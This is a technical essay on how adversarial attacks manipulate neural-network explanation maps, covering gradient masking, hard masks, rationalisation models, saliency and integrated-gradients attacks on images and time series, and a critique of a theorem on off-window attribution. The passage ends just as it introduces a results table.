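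Hard concrete gates stretch z to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, and then clip it to between 0 and 1. A draw of z = 0.05 stretches to −0.04 and is clipped to exactly 0, so its derivative is zero, while z = 0.3 stretches to 0.26 and keeps a nonzero derivative. Like sparsity penalties, these gates can produce exact zeros, but the probability of a zero changes smoothly with p.

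For any of these gates, if the explainer returns the probabilities p, the gradient of the explanation is the gradient of p. If it returns one hard draw instead, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and repeating the calculation can give a different map for the same input.

### Straight-through estimators

With a straight-through estimator, software returns a nonzero gradient for a hard mask, although the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the mask is 1 when p exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the backward pass treats it as equal to p. The software then returns a derivative of 1 for every p. If p rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the estimated change in the mask is 0.01, but the mask stays at 0. If p rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the estimated change is 0.02, but the mask changes by 1.

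The substitute derivative is useful for optimisation because it usually has the right sign. Queen and colleagues remark that straight-through estimators work in practice, although little theory justifies them. Wang and colleagues use one in their attack to choose which segments of the series to change.

So software can return a nonzero gradient for a map that isn't locally sensitive, or a zero gradient for one that isn't stable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a classifier whose backward pass uses a soft mapping that poorly approximates the hard one in the forward pass. To test it, the researchers compute attacks with the soft mapping and run the resulting inputs through the real model. They also run Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and report the lowest accuracy under any attack.

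### Which map does TimeX report?

Queen and colleagues define TimeX's explanation as p, the generator's probabilities, and not as the binary mask that the copied model receives in training. Wang and colleagues' exception therefore does not seem to cover TimeX, even though the paper's abstract refers to "discrete attribution maps".

They use a binary mask there because a soft one can leave a pattern intact. Suppose a classifier looks for the largest value in a series, and the series contains 10 and 4. A soft mask of 0.5 on the first and 0.9 on the second turns them into 5 and 3.6. The first value is still the largest, so the copied model can make the right prediction, but the mask ranks the second value as more important.

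Hard masking does improve the explanations. On heart recordings, Queen and colleagues measured how well the scores identify the part of each beat that is relevant to the diagnosis, using the area under the precision–recall curve. It was 0.472 with the straight-through estimator and 0.401 with soft masking. (The paper's text gives a gain of 9.44%, which doesn't match these figures.)

The hard mask thus affects what the generator learns, but the reported p is differentiable, so the exception for hard masks doesn't apply to it. The exception would apply to a binary version, for example if a clinician's screen showed only the cells with p above 0.5. That map would have zero gradient almost everywhere, but cells with p near 0.5 could still appear or disappear after a small change in the input.

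Wang and colleagues state that their attack needs the explainer's gradients, so it applies directly only to differentiable explainers. An explainer that returned only the binary map would block the attack in its current form. An attacker could still work with p or use a query-based method.

### Gradient masking in classifiers

A defence causes gradient masking when it leaves an attacker without useful gradients, whether or not harmful inputs still exist. A blocked attack can therefore make a classifier seem safer than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on input changes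 that the original papers had set.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, uses hard thresholds to replace each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones showing which levels the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The derivative of this code is zero almost everywhere. Its inventors' own attack reduced a network for small colour images to 50% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

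Athalye and colleagues kept the thresholds in the forward pass and used the derivative of a continuous ramp in the backward pass. They call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, and the straight-through estimator is a special case of it. Accuracy fell to 1% with half the budget and to 0% with the full budget. Using the smooth function in both passes was much less effective or failed completely, so the forward pass should use the real model where possible.

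Randomness gave little more protection than thresholds did. Another of the seven defences sets randomly chosen activations to zero, much as random gates do. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step from one random draw. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, accuracy fell to 0% with the same budget of 0.031. The same averaging should work against an explainer that reports a random hard mask.

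They also list signs that an attack has failed because of the gradients and not because the model is robust:

- Attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with full access.
- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Random search finds harmful inputs that gradient methods miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Even an unlimited budget doesn't give the attack a 100% success rate.

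The first sign appeared in the results for a network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Its accuracy was 80% under the inventors' own attack, but only 67% on adversarial inputs built for a different network. The ramp attack reduced it to 30%, below the 47% of a network with adversarial training alone.

A top-k rule was soon used as a defence. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. It argued that a small change in an early layer can completely reorganise the activations in later ones, and that no smooth approximation of such a network was known. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested this defence because its success would have contradicted the view that gradient masking is a fundamental flaw. According to *Beware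 the Black-Box* (2020), researchers showed that the defence was vulnerable, using 400 attack steps and a gradient estimate based on averaging. For a map that jumps, averaging over nearby inputs likewise gives a usable derivative where the exact one is zero.

Researchers still check defences for gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposed measuring the effect directly, because designing a new attack for each suspicious defence is slow. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies the 2018 guidelines to its own defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, lists gradient masking as a recurring problem and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic models, random models, models with several types of input, and AI agents.

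All these tests concern predictions. An explanation attack has a different loss but uses the same kind of optimiser, which also fails when the gradient is zero. A hard-masked explainer could therefore resist such an attack either because the margins are large or because the gradient is zero. Repeating the attack on the raw scores would help distinguish the two.

### Models that select their input

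Hard masks can also be part of the model being explained. In a rationalisation model for text, one part selects some of the words or sentences, and the other predicts from the selection alone. The selection, or rationale, serves as the explanation. As with a fixed mask on the input, the prediction doesn't depend on the hidden words while the selection stays the same. But the model computes the selection from the text, so changing the text can change the selection.

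*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tests two such models, VIB and SPECTRA, against a standard model that reads the full text. VIB uses relaxed random gates in training and selects the k highest-scoring pieces of text at test time. SPECTRA computes its mask by solving a constrained optimisation problem. The attack inserts a misleading sentence that doesn't change the correct answer, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review. These sentences were written without using any model's gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the results.

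The table gives scores before and after the insertion, averaged over sentences at the start and end of the text. The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for SQuAD, which uses F1.

| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (question answering) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
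| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models with rationales are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fall less under attack. That is generous, because these models often start from lower scores. On SQuAD, the full-text model still has the highest score after the attack. The advantage is large only for beer reviews, and on hotel reviews hard selection makes the model much more vulnerable.

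The difference between beer and hotel reviews comes from what the mask selects. When a sentence about a car being "dirty" or "clean" was added to hotel reviews, VIB included the adjective in its rationale 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so 50% of the time. In beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. If a hard mask leaves out the inserted text, that text doesn't reach the predictor. If the mask selects it, the prediction is based on a short extract in which the misleading words may have more weight than in the full review.

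The sentence's position also matters. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence was at the end of the text, but to 40.9 when the same kind of sentence was at the start.

Training on rationales marked by people didn't help. On FEVER, it increased VIB's loss of accuracy from 5.2 to 8.8 points. Adding two random Wikipedia sentences to each training text and penalising the model for selecting them raised VIB's accuracy on FEVER under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%. The share of cases in which VIB selected the right evidence and left out the inserted sentence rose from 32% to 65%. This is good evidence that the robustness comes from selecting the right evidence, not from hard masking as such.

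Chen and colleagues thought strong gradient-based attacks would probably break all the models. Zhang, Kong and colleagues later used such an attack in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) to change the rationale while preserving the prediction. The attack inserts the same 25 words or word fragments into every text, five at each of five positions. To choose them, it takes a gradient step in the space of word representations, looks up the 15 nearest vocabulary entries, and keeps the replacement that lowers the loss most. The masks contain only zeros and ones, but the models produce them with a Gumbel–Softmax relaxation, which lets a gradient through.

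Across five models and five datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that the attacks made models select more meaningless words. Using a stronger language model and training on human rationales each made the explanations easier to influence. Inserting 25 pieces of text is a much larger change than a small sign step on a time series, so we can infer little from this result about how often a hard mask on a time series would change. The result does show that a gradient-based attack can change a binary explanation without changing the prediction.

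## How do attacks on explanations use attribution gradients?

An attacker who wants to change an explanation but not the prediction has to find an input that looks like the original, leaves the model's output about the same and moves the attribution map. The two papers that founded this line of work set up the search differently. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, maximises a measure of how far the map has moved. No entry of the input may change by more than ε, and the predicted label has to stay the same. Dombrowski and colleagues instead choose a target map T and minimise

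‖A(x̃) − T‖² + γ‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖²

where x̃ is the changed input, F is the vector of the model's outputs and γ sets how much a change in those outputs counts. Nothing in this loss limits the size of the input change. The search starts from the original picture, and the researchers checked afterwards how similar the two pictures were.

### Where the attribution Jacobian comes in

Both searches follow a gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared distance to the target is

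2Jᵀ(A(x̃) − T)

where J is the attribution Jacobian and Jᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. For each input coordinate, this formula multiplies every score's distance from its target by the rate at which that score changes with the coordinate, and adds up the results. The output term contributes nothing at the start, because the output hasn't changed yet, so the Jacobian alone decides the first step.

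For the product x₁x₂, moving the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) changes the signed saliency from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1) but barely changes the output. An attacker can use the formula to find this move in one step. If the target is (0.9, 1.1), the gradient at (1, 1) is (−0.2, 0.2), and subtracting half of it from the input gives (1.1, 0.9).

If J is zero, the formula gives zero for every target, so the search stays at its starting point. This happens for saliency in a ReLU network, so both papers ran the search on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU.

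A nonzero Jacobian isn't always enough either. With a zero baseline, the two integrated gradients (IG) scores of x₁x₂ are equal at every input. If an attacker at (1, 1) tries to move the scores from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6), every entry of J is ½, but the two contributions to the gradient of the attack loss cancel, so that gradient is zero. No search method could reach the target, because no input has that map.

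### The first experiments on photographs

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* reports attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. The attacks targeted saliency, IG and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. The researchers divided each map by the sum of its absolute scores, so an attack had to change the relative importance of pixels, not just the size of the scores.

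The attacks had three goals: reducing the total score of the pixels that had ranked highest, moving the attribution map's centre of mass as far as possible, and concentrating attribution in a chosen region. The main limit on the perturbation was 8, on the 0 to 255 scale for colour values.

Random noise that moved every value up or down by 8 left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000, for all three explainers. Two unrelated maps of a typical ImageNet input, with about 50,000 pixels, would share about 2% of their top 1,000. The attacks on the top pixels and on the centre of mass reduced the overlap far more than noise did, without changing any label or significantly changing the model's confidence.

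However, measuring overlap this way exaggerates how different a map looks. Random noise changed which pixels ranked highest but left the map's overall shape mostly intact. The shift in the centre of mass matched visible changes better, and the attack that targeted this shift produced the most noticeable changes.

IG was the hardest of the three to attack on every measure, including the shift in the centre of mass. One likely reason is that a small change to the input hardly moves the part of IG's path near the baseline. But in one example, where the network correctly recognised a trailer truck, the attack moved the focus of all three maps, including IG's, to a cloud above the truck. There are no averages for this type of attack, since each picture needs its own target region.

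### Why tiny changes add up

For saliency, the first-order change in the map is Hδ, where H is the model's Hessian and δ is the change in the input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* uses this to argue that fragility grows with the number of input coordinates. Its example is a model g(w·x), a weighted sum followed by a smooth function g. Every slope then changes by the same relative amount,

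(w·δ) × g″/g′

If δ moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and its d weights are equal, that sum is √d, which is 10 for 100 coordinates and 100 for 10,000.

The example is flawed because every score changes by the same factor. After the paper's normalisation, the map is |w| divided by its sum at every input, so no attack can change it. A model needs at least two components for credit to pass from one to the other.

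The argument works with a slightly larger example. Suppose a model has 20,000 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and its output is ½p² + ½q², where p is the sum of the first 10,000 inputs divided by 100 and q is the sum of the rest divided by 100. If 5,050 inputs in each half are 1, then p and q are both 1, the output is 1 and every slope is 0.01. Raising every input in the first half by 0.001 and lowering every input in the second half by 0.001 changes p to 1.1 and q to 0.9. The output rises only to 1.01, but the slopes become 0.011 in the first half and 0.009 in the second. The two halves were equally important before, and changing each input by 0.1% has made the first over 20% more important than the second. Random changes of the same size would typically move p and q by only about 0.001.

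The attack can leave the prediction unchanged because the changes to p and q have opposite effects on the output but move the map in the same direction.

Maps for the small CIFAR-10 pictures were harder to attack than maps for ImageNet photographs, as the argument from dimension implies. But the researchers used a different network for each set of images, so the number of pixels may not be the only cause of the difference.

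### Matching an arbitrary map

For each run, Dombrowski and colleagues picked two random ImageNet pictures, computed the explanation map of one, and changed the other until its map looked the same. For example, a picture of a dog ended up with the explanation map of a picture of a cat.

They did this with 100 pictures for each of six explainers on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Three were saliency, gradient times input and IG. The other three were guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, which pass a signal backwards through the network under modified rules.

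The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets as measured by structural similarity, correlation and mean squared error. The classification stayed the same in every case, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. The researchers obtained comparable results for saliency on three other convolutional networks, and successfully attacked relevance propagation on CIFAR-10.

This is stronger evidence than a drop in overlap, because noise can scramble a ranking but won't produce an image of a cat. It also shows that the attribution Jacobian of a real network can move the map in very many directions, unlike the Jacobian of IG for x₁x₂.

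### What recent studies find on newer networks

Those experiments used convolutional networks from the 2010s. Many image models are now vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches and combine information across them. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks three transformer versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The explanation is a heatmap of how closely each patch matches the text.

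This heatmap consists of similarities between the model's internal vectors and involves no derivative of the output. The heatmap's gradient therefore needs only first derivatives of the model, so zero second derivatives can't stall the attack.

The table compares each picture before and after the attack. The overlap is the number of patches that rank highest both times, divided by the number that rank highest at least once. The last column compares CLIP's vectors for the whole picture, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Each range covers the three versions of CLIP.

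| Pictures | Overlap of top patches | Similarity of picture vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 0.81–0.95 |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 0.93–0.97 |

The attack clearly works, in that it changes the map but changes no predicted probability by more than 0.004. But an overlap of 0.45 means that roughly 62% of the top patches remained top patches, and on Flickr30k 84% to 93% did. Babadi and Karimipour describe the maps as systematically redirected, which seems too strong for Flickr30k.

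Changes computed on one version of CLIP partly carried over to the others. Changes made on one of the smaller models gave an overlap of 0.63 when tested on the largest, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for direct attacks. An attacker may therefore not need the exact model, although the tests covered only one family of models.

Transformers don't seem to have more stable IG maps than convolutional networks. Myana and colleagues applied 50 random changes to each of 100 ImageNet pictures and recorded the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the relative change in the picture. For IG, this ratio was between 19 and 30 on three convolutional networks, and 21, 42 and 134 on three transformers. These figures are lower limits on the worst case, because an attack could find more damaging changes than random ones.

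There is much less evidence for language models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures how the influence of each layer on the loss differs between ordinary texts and adversarial versions of them. It doesn't test whether someone could change the attribution map over the words while keeping the output fixed. Zhang and colleagues come closest, with a result on rationalisation models that needed 25 inserted pieces of text. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change all of them by a tiny amount, and the argument from dimension doesn't carry over directly.

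### Attacks without gradients

An explainer may be open to attack even if its scores have no usable gradient or the attacker can't see inside the model. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) tested an attacker who can only submit pictures and read the class probabilities and the map. The attacker's goal was the same as in the dog and cat experiment.

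The method makes many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and computes the attacker's loss for each copy. Noise that lowers the loss gets more weight when computing the next step of the search. On average, this gives the gradient of the loss averaged over the noise, by the same identity that yields smoothed attribution gradients.

The averaged gradient can be large where the exact gradient is zero. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0.45, 0.45), both saliency scores are 0, and so are their gradients. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each input, about 24% of the noisy copies have x₁ + x₂ > 1, where both scores are 1. Each averaged score has a slope of about 2.2 in each input, so the attacker learns that raising the inputs will change the map.

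Vitrack Tamam and colleagues ran the attack on 100 pairs of pictures for each combination of network, data and explainer, using up to 50,000 queries per pair. They tested five explainers and four pretrained networks, and report that the maps came to resemble the chosen targets while the pictures looked virtually unchanged.

None of the five explainers uses a hard mask, so the claims here about hard masks are inferences, though fairly safe ones. The search requires only that the map change somewhere within range of the noise. If a mask entry stays at 0 for all nearby inputs, its averaged gradient is also zero, and the entry is stable. If the entry is just below a threshold, some noisy copies of the input will switch it on. The need for gradients is therefore a limitation of Wang and colleagues' method.

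*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* proposes discretising the input as a possible defence, such as with thermometer encoding. Athalye and colleagues broke thermometer encoding, among other defences, for predictions, and there's little reason to expect it to work better for explanations.

Computation time is a better obstacle. Crabbé and van der Schaar needed 15.7 seconds per mask, and at that rate 50,000 queries in a row would take nine days for a single series. A service can also make the search harder by limiting the number of queries or showing only a coarse map.

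Some attacks, however, hardly search. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) take a picture from the class that the model considers second most likely, find the pixels that matter most for that class and blend them faintly into the original. This takes one step and uses only predictions and explanations. It changed the maps from saliency, IG and a variant of DeepLIFT significantly more than Gaussian noise did, and it worked better on a vision transformer than on a convolutional network. The maps changed most with the strongest blends, which were quite visible.

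### Attacks with other aims

An ordinary adversarial attack aims only for a wrong prediction. Its loss contains only the model's output, so the attribution Jacobian doesn't affect which change the attacker chooses, though it still determines, to first order, what that change does to the explanation. Babadi and Karimipour found that standard attacks on CLIP's predictions didn't shift the heatmaps the way their own attack did, even with much larger budgets. An attacker who wants both a wrong label and a particular map, like the one Wang and colleagues study, needs the gradients of both the prediction and the map.

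Someone who controls the model can change the weights instead of the input. Heo and colleagues trained networks to produce misleading heatmaps, as Babadi and Karimipour summarise. Sarpong and Commey describe a result by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates but its LIME and KernelSHAP explanations look innocent. Both methods query the model on altered copies of the input. These copies often look unlike real data, so a model can detect them and discriminate only on real inputs. A zero attribution gradient with respect to the input does not protect against changes to the weights. For ReLU(wx) with wx above 0, saliency is w, whose derivative is 0 with respect to the input but 1 with respect to the weight.

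### Is a changed map an error?

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* warns against concluding from its results that the explainers are broken. On this view, the network is fragile. Saliency measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input. The attack changes the input, which changes the sensitivities, and saliency measures the new ones correctly. For x₁x₂ at (1.1, 0.9), the map is (0.9, 1.1), and raising x₂ by 0.01 does raise the output by 0.011. The map from before the attack, (1, 1), would be wrong at this input.

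In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize the usual tests for treating two inputs as alike because their pixels are close. In one of their examples, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies. Different maps for the misclassified copies shouldn't count against the explainer. They propose comparing maps only between inputs that are close together and get nearly the same score for the predicted class.

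This requirement is sensible, but the attacks are still a problem under it. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the output almost constant and still replaced the map. In their experiments, Kiourti and colleagues let the score vary about as far as it could without changing the label. They also average over similar inputs, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one.

Equal outputs don't guarantee equal computations. The model x₁x₂ returns 4 at both (1, 4) and (2, 2), but its slopes differ at the two points. In a more realistic example, with CLIP on ImageNet, the attack left the predicted probabilities almost unchanged, but for two of the three models it turned the vector for the whole picture by about 36 degrees. The network was processing the picture differently, so a different heatmap might have been correct.

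The reply is that a doctor reads a heatmap as showing which part of the X-ray supports the diagnosis, not as a table of slopes at one exact set of pixel values. The attack changes neither the diagnosis nor anything the doctor can see in the X-ray, so an explanation that moves from the lung to the edge of the picture misleads the doctor even if every derivative in it is right. This reply seems correct to the extent that people do use heatmaps this way. The objection shows that saliency maps give accurate derivatives, but the doctor wanted to know what supports the diagnosis.

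The explainer can also contribute to the change in the map, since IG was harder to attack than saliency on the same pictures and network. Myana and colleagues make a related distinction for path methods that divide each change in the output among the features. When the input changes, part of the change in the map comes from the output rising differently along the path, which a faithful method should show. The rest comes from the method dividing the same rise differently. They don't treat this second part as pure error, because the gradients that cause it also help distinguish important features from unimportant ones.

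In one case, which Dombrowski and colleagues describe, Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it, so the computation provably stayed the same. For example, gradient times input gives (3, −4) for F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 at (1, 2). Adding 10 to both inputs and subtracting 10 from the constant leaves the output and both slopes unchanged, but the scores become (33, −24). IG with a zero baseline gives the same two maps. Saliency doesn't change, and neither does IG if the baseline moves with the input, so the change in the map comes entirely from which input the method treats as zero.

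## Do attacks on the prediction spread attribution over the input?

An attack that aims only for a wrong label can still change the explanation, because it changes the input. Wang and colleagues argue that these changes have a typical form, with attribution spreading over the whole series. Their theorem, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concerns a single dense sign step of size ε towards the attacker's target label, on a series with d coordinates. If Ω is the target window and |Ω| the number of coordinates in it, then d − |Ω| coordinates are off-window. Under three assumptions, and for ε in a certain range, the expected sum of absolute off-window scores after the step is at least

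c × ε × (d − |Ω|)

where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on d. Doubling the number of off-window coordinates therefore doubles the guaranteed amount. The reference explanation is zero outside the window, so the total difference between the new map and the reference is at least as large.

### The three assumptions and the proof

Let s be the list of signs of the loss gradient, each 1 or −1, so that the step is −εs. The assumptions concern a set of sensitive coordinates that makes up at least a share η of the off-window ones. For each sensitive coordinate i:

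- The average size of ∇Aᵢ·s is at least γ. This is the sum of the entries of the score's gradient, each multiplied by the matching sign in s.
- The second derivative of Aᵢ in the direction s is at most L in size all along the step.
- The average size of the score on clean series is at most β₀, the clean background.

By Taylor's theorem, the new score is the clean score, plus a first-order change of −ε∇Aᵢ·s, plus a remainder of at most ½Lε² in size. At worst, the clean score and the remainder both work against the first-order change. The average size of the new score is therefore at least

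γε − β₀ − ½Lε²

If ε is at least 4β₀/γ, the background subtracts at most a quarter of γε. If ε is also at most γ/(2L), the remainder subtracts at most another quarter. This leaves at least ½γε for each sensitive coordinate. There are at least η(d − |Ω|) such coordinates, so the theorem holds with c = ½ηγ.

For example, take γ = 1, L = 2, β₀ = 0.02 and 900 off-window coordinates, half of them sensitive. The allowed range for ε is 0.08 to 0.25. At ε = 0.1, each sensitive score has an average size of at least 0.1 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.07, though the theorem's bound is the weaker 0.05. The sensitive scores therefore total at least 450 × 0.05 = 22.5 in average size, compared with at most 9 before the attack.

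Wang and colleagues describe this as an increase in off-window attribution, which goes slightly beyond the proof. The assumptions don't limit the scores of the other 450 coordinates. If each of those scores fell from 0.1 to 0, their sum would drop by 45, and the off-window total could fall even though the sensitive scores had risen.

### A nonzero gradient is not enough

Wang and colleagues support the sensitivity assumption by arguing that most off-window scores have nonzero gradients and that the terms of ∇Aᵢ·s would cancel exactly only by an unlikely coincidence. But the theorem needs γ to be large, not just positive. The allowed range for ε is empty unless

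γ² ≥ 8Lβ₀

With L = 2 and β₀ = 0.02, γ must be at least 0.57.

Partial cancellation is normal, though exact cancellation is unlikely. If a score's gradient has 900 entries of size 0.001 and all their signs match those in s, the sum is 0.9. If the signs are unrelated, the sum is typically about 0.03. The matched sum grows in proportion to d, while the unmatched sum typically grows only in proportion to the square root of d.

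The constant c is independent of d only if γ and η are too. A longer series usually needs a newly trained model and explainer, and the assumptions don't ensure that γ and η stay the same.

A map whose absolute scores sum to 1 can hold at most 1 unit of attribution off-window, not 22.5, so γ has to shrink as the number of off-window coordinates grows. With ε = 0.1 and η = ½, the theorem can apply to 900 off-window coordinates only if γ is at most 0.044, and to 9,000 only if it is at most 0.0044. The bound then no longer grows with the length of the series. This objection doesn't apply to TimeX++, whose scores each lie between 0 and 1 but needn't sum to 1.

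### Scores that can't be negative

Explainers such as TimeX and TimeX++ have a different problem with the assumptions, because their scores can't fall below 0. Suppose an off-window score is 0.02 and rises at a rate of 1 in the direction of the attack. In the opposite direction it falls at the same rate, so it would pass 0 after a distance of 0.02 unless the slope flattened quickly. To stay non-negative, the score must have a second derivative of at least 1²/(2 × 0.02) = 25 somewhere on that side, but the example above assumed that L was 2.

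If a score is never negative and its second derivative is at most L on both sides of the clean series, then γ² is at most 2Lβ₀. But the theorem requires γ² to be at least 8Lβ₀. Both can't be true when γ is positive, so the allowed range is always empty under these conditions. The theorem's curvature assumption covers only the side towards which the attack moves, so the range could be non-empty if the scores were much more curved on the other side, but there is no obvious reason why they should be.

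For example, a sigmoid has a slope of about 0.02 at a score of 0.02, so its input must change at a rate of about 51 for the score to change at a rate of 1. If the input's rate of change is constant, the second derivative of the score is about 49, which puts the upper limit on ε at about 0.01, well below the lower limit of 0.08.

Scores from integrated gradients (IG) can be negative, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Off-window attribution may also grow under TimeX or TimeX++ in practice, but this theorem doesn't prove that it must.

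### Curvature, kinks and the clean background

For IG, the curvature L can grow with the length of the series. In a quadratic model with Hessian H and a zero baseline, the IG score is ½xᵢ(Hx)ᵢ, and its second derivative in the direction s is sᵢ(Hs)ᵢ. The absolute value of this derivative is at most the sum of the absolute entries in row i of H, and equals that sum when the terms sᵢHᵢⱼsⱼ all have the same sign. If each entry has absolute value 0.002, L can be 2 with 1,000 coordinates and 8 with 4,000. With γ = 1 and β₀ = 0.02, the range for the longer series is empty, because its lower end would be 0.08 and its upper end 0.0625.

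The sensitivity can grow as well, because ∇Aᵢ·s equals ½sᵢ(Hx)ᵢ + ½xᵢ(Hs)ᵢ and the last term contains the same row of H. But that term is multiplied by xᵢ, which is close to zero in the quiet parts of a recording. If the series gets longer only by adding quiet time steps, (Hx)ᵢ hardly changes either, so L can grow while γ stays about the same. The theorem is therefore least useful for long recordings with one short event, where a localised explanation seems most natural. When the range is empty, the theorem gives no guarantee, but strong curvature may still push the scores even further.

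The proof needs a second derivative, which may not exist in a ReLU network because saliency jumps between linear pieces, as Sarpong and Commey also note. Inside a piece, the gradient of saliency is zero, so γ is zero too.

The conclusion can also fail for a continuous score with a kink. For example, an off-window score of max(0, x) has slope 1 at x = 0.02 and no curvature on either side of the kink. With ε = 0.1, the Taylor argument would give a new score of at least 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08, but an attack that lowers x by 0.1 makes the score 0. A softplus version has a second derivative everywhere, but L grows as the softplus gets closer to ReLU.

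The clean background may not be small either. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows noisy saliency maps for an ordinary ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and sparse ones for versions trained on adversarial examples. It attributes the sparsity to an implicit penalty on the sum of absolute gradient entries. This fits the sign step, whose first-order effect on the loss is ε times that sum. So adversarial training may reduce β₀, but could also reduce the sensitivity γ.

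*TimeX++* penalises the divergence of each score from a target probability r and uses r = 0.5 in all its experiments. This penalty alone would set every score to 0.5, so any low background has to come from the other terms in the training objective.

### Random signs and repeated steps

The proof doesn't require the step to attack the prediction. It uses the signs in s only through the sensitivity and curvature assumptions, so any other list of signs that satisfies both would work equally well. The sensitivity assumption is even easier to justify for random signs. By Khintchine's inequality, the average size of ∇Aᵢ·s is then at least 0.7 times the length of the gradient ∇Aᵢ, so partial cancellation can't make that average arbitrarily small.

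In a linear model, random noise can spread just as much attribution as an attack. Suppose the model is a weighted sum with weights of size 0.01, and 900 off-window inputs are at a zero baseline. A sign step of 0.1 that lowers the output gives each of these inputs an IG score of −0.001. The absolute scores sum to 0.9, and the output falls by 0.9. If the steps have random signs instead, each score is 0.001 or −0.001, and the absolute scores still sum to 0.9. But the effects on the output mostly cancel, so it typically changes by only about 0.03.

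Unlike noise, an attack that changes the output must also change the IG scores, because completeness requires their sum to change by the same amount. If an attack lowers a class probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the absolute changes in the scores sum to at least 0.8. This holds for any network where IG satisfies completeness, without assumptions about γ or L. But completeness doesn't determine where the changes occur, and the guaranteed total is never more than 1, however long the series is.

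The theorem also covers only one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger and more common attack, takes many small gradient steps and clips the total change to the budget after each one. Wang and colleagues tuned it over 100 to 300 iterations. Applying the theorem repeatedly doesn't work, because each step raises the background for the next. In the example with 900 off-window coordinates, the sensitive scores have an average size of at least 0.07 after the first step. A second step would require an ε of at least 0.28, above the upper limit of 0.25.

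### What the measurements compare

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on correctly classified series and chose the target label at random from the incorrect labels. The classifier was a transformer, and the reference explanation marked the cells known to determine the original class.

They measured agreement with the reference mainly by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), and did not report the sum of off-window scores, which is the quantity in the theorem. AUPRC is computed by ranking the cells from highest to lowest score and moving down the list. At each point, precision is the share of cells so far that lie in the window, and recall is the share of window cells found so far. AUPRC averages the precision over all levels of recall. It is 1 if every window cell ranks above every cell outside the window, and about equal to the window's share of all cells if the ranking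 is random.

AUPRC depends only on the ranking of the cells, so it doesn't always track the theorem's sum. Suppose all window cells have scores of about 0.9 and 900 other cells rise from 0 to 0.1. Off-window attribution increases by 90, but AUPRC stays at 1. If instead 10 window cells have slightly different scores around 0.5 and 10 other cells rise from 0.4 to 0.6, off-window attribution increases by only 2, but AUPRC falls from 1 to about 0.33.

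The area under recall (AUR) is the share of window cells whose score reaches a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A cell with a score of 0.7 reaches 70% of the thresholds, so AUR is the average score inside the window, on the scale used for the evaluation.

The table compares PGD with random sign noise under the same budget, using TimeX++ as the explainer. LowVar, SeqComb-UV and SeqComb-MV are synthetic datasets, and ECG contains heartbeats. Each cell gives the value after noise, then after PGD.

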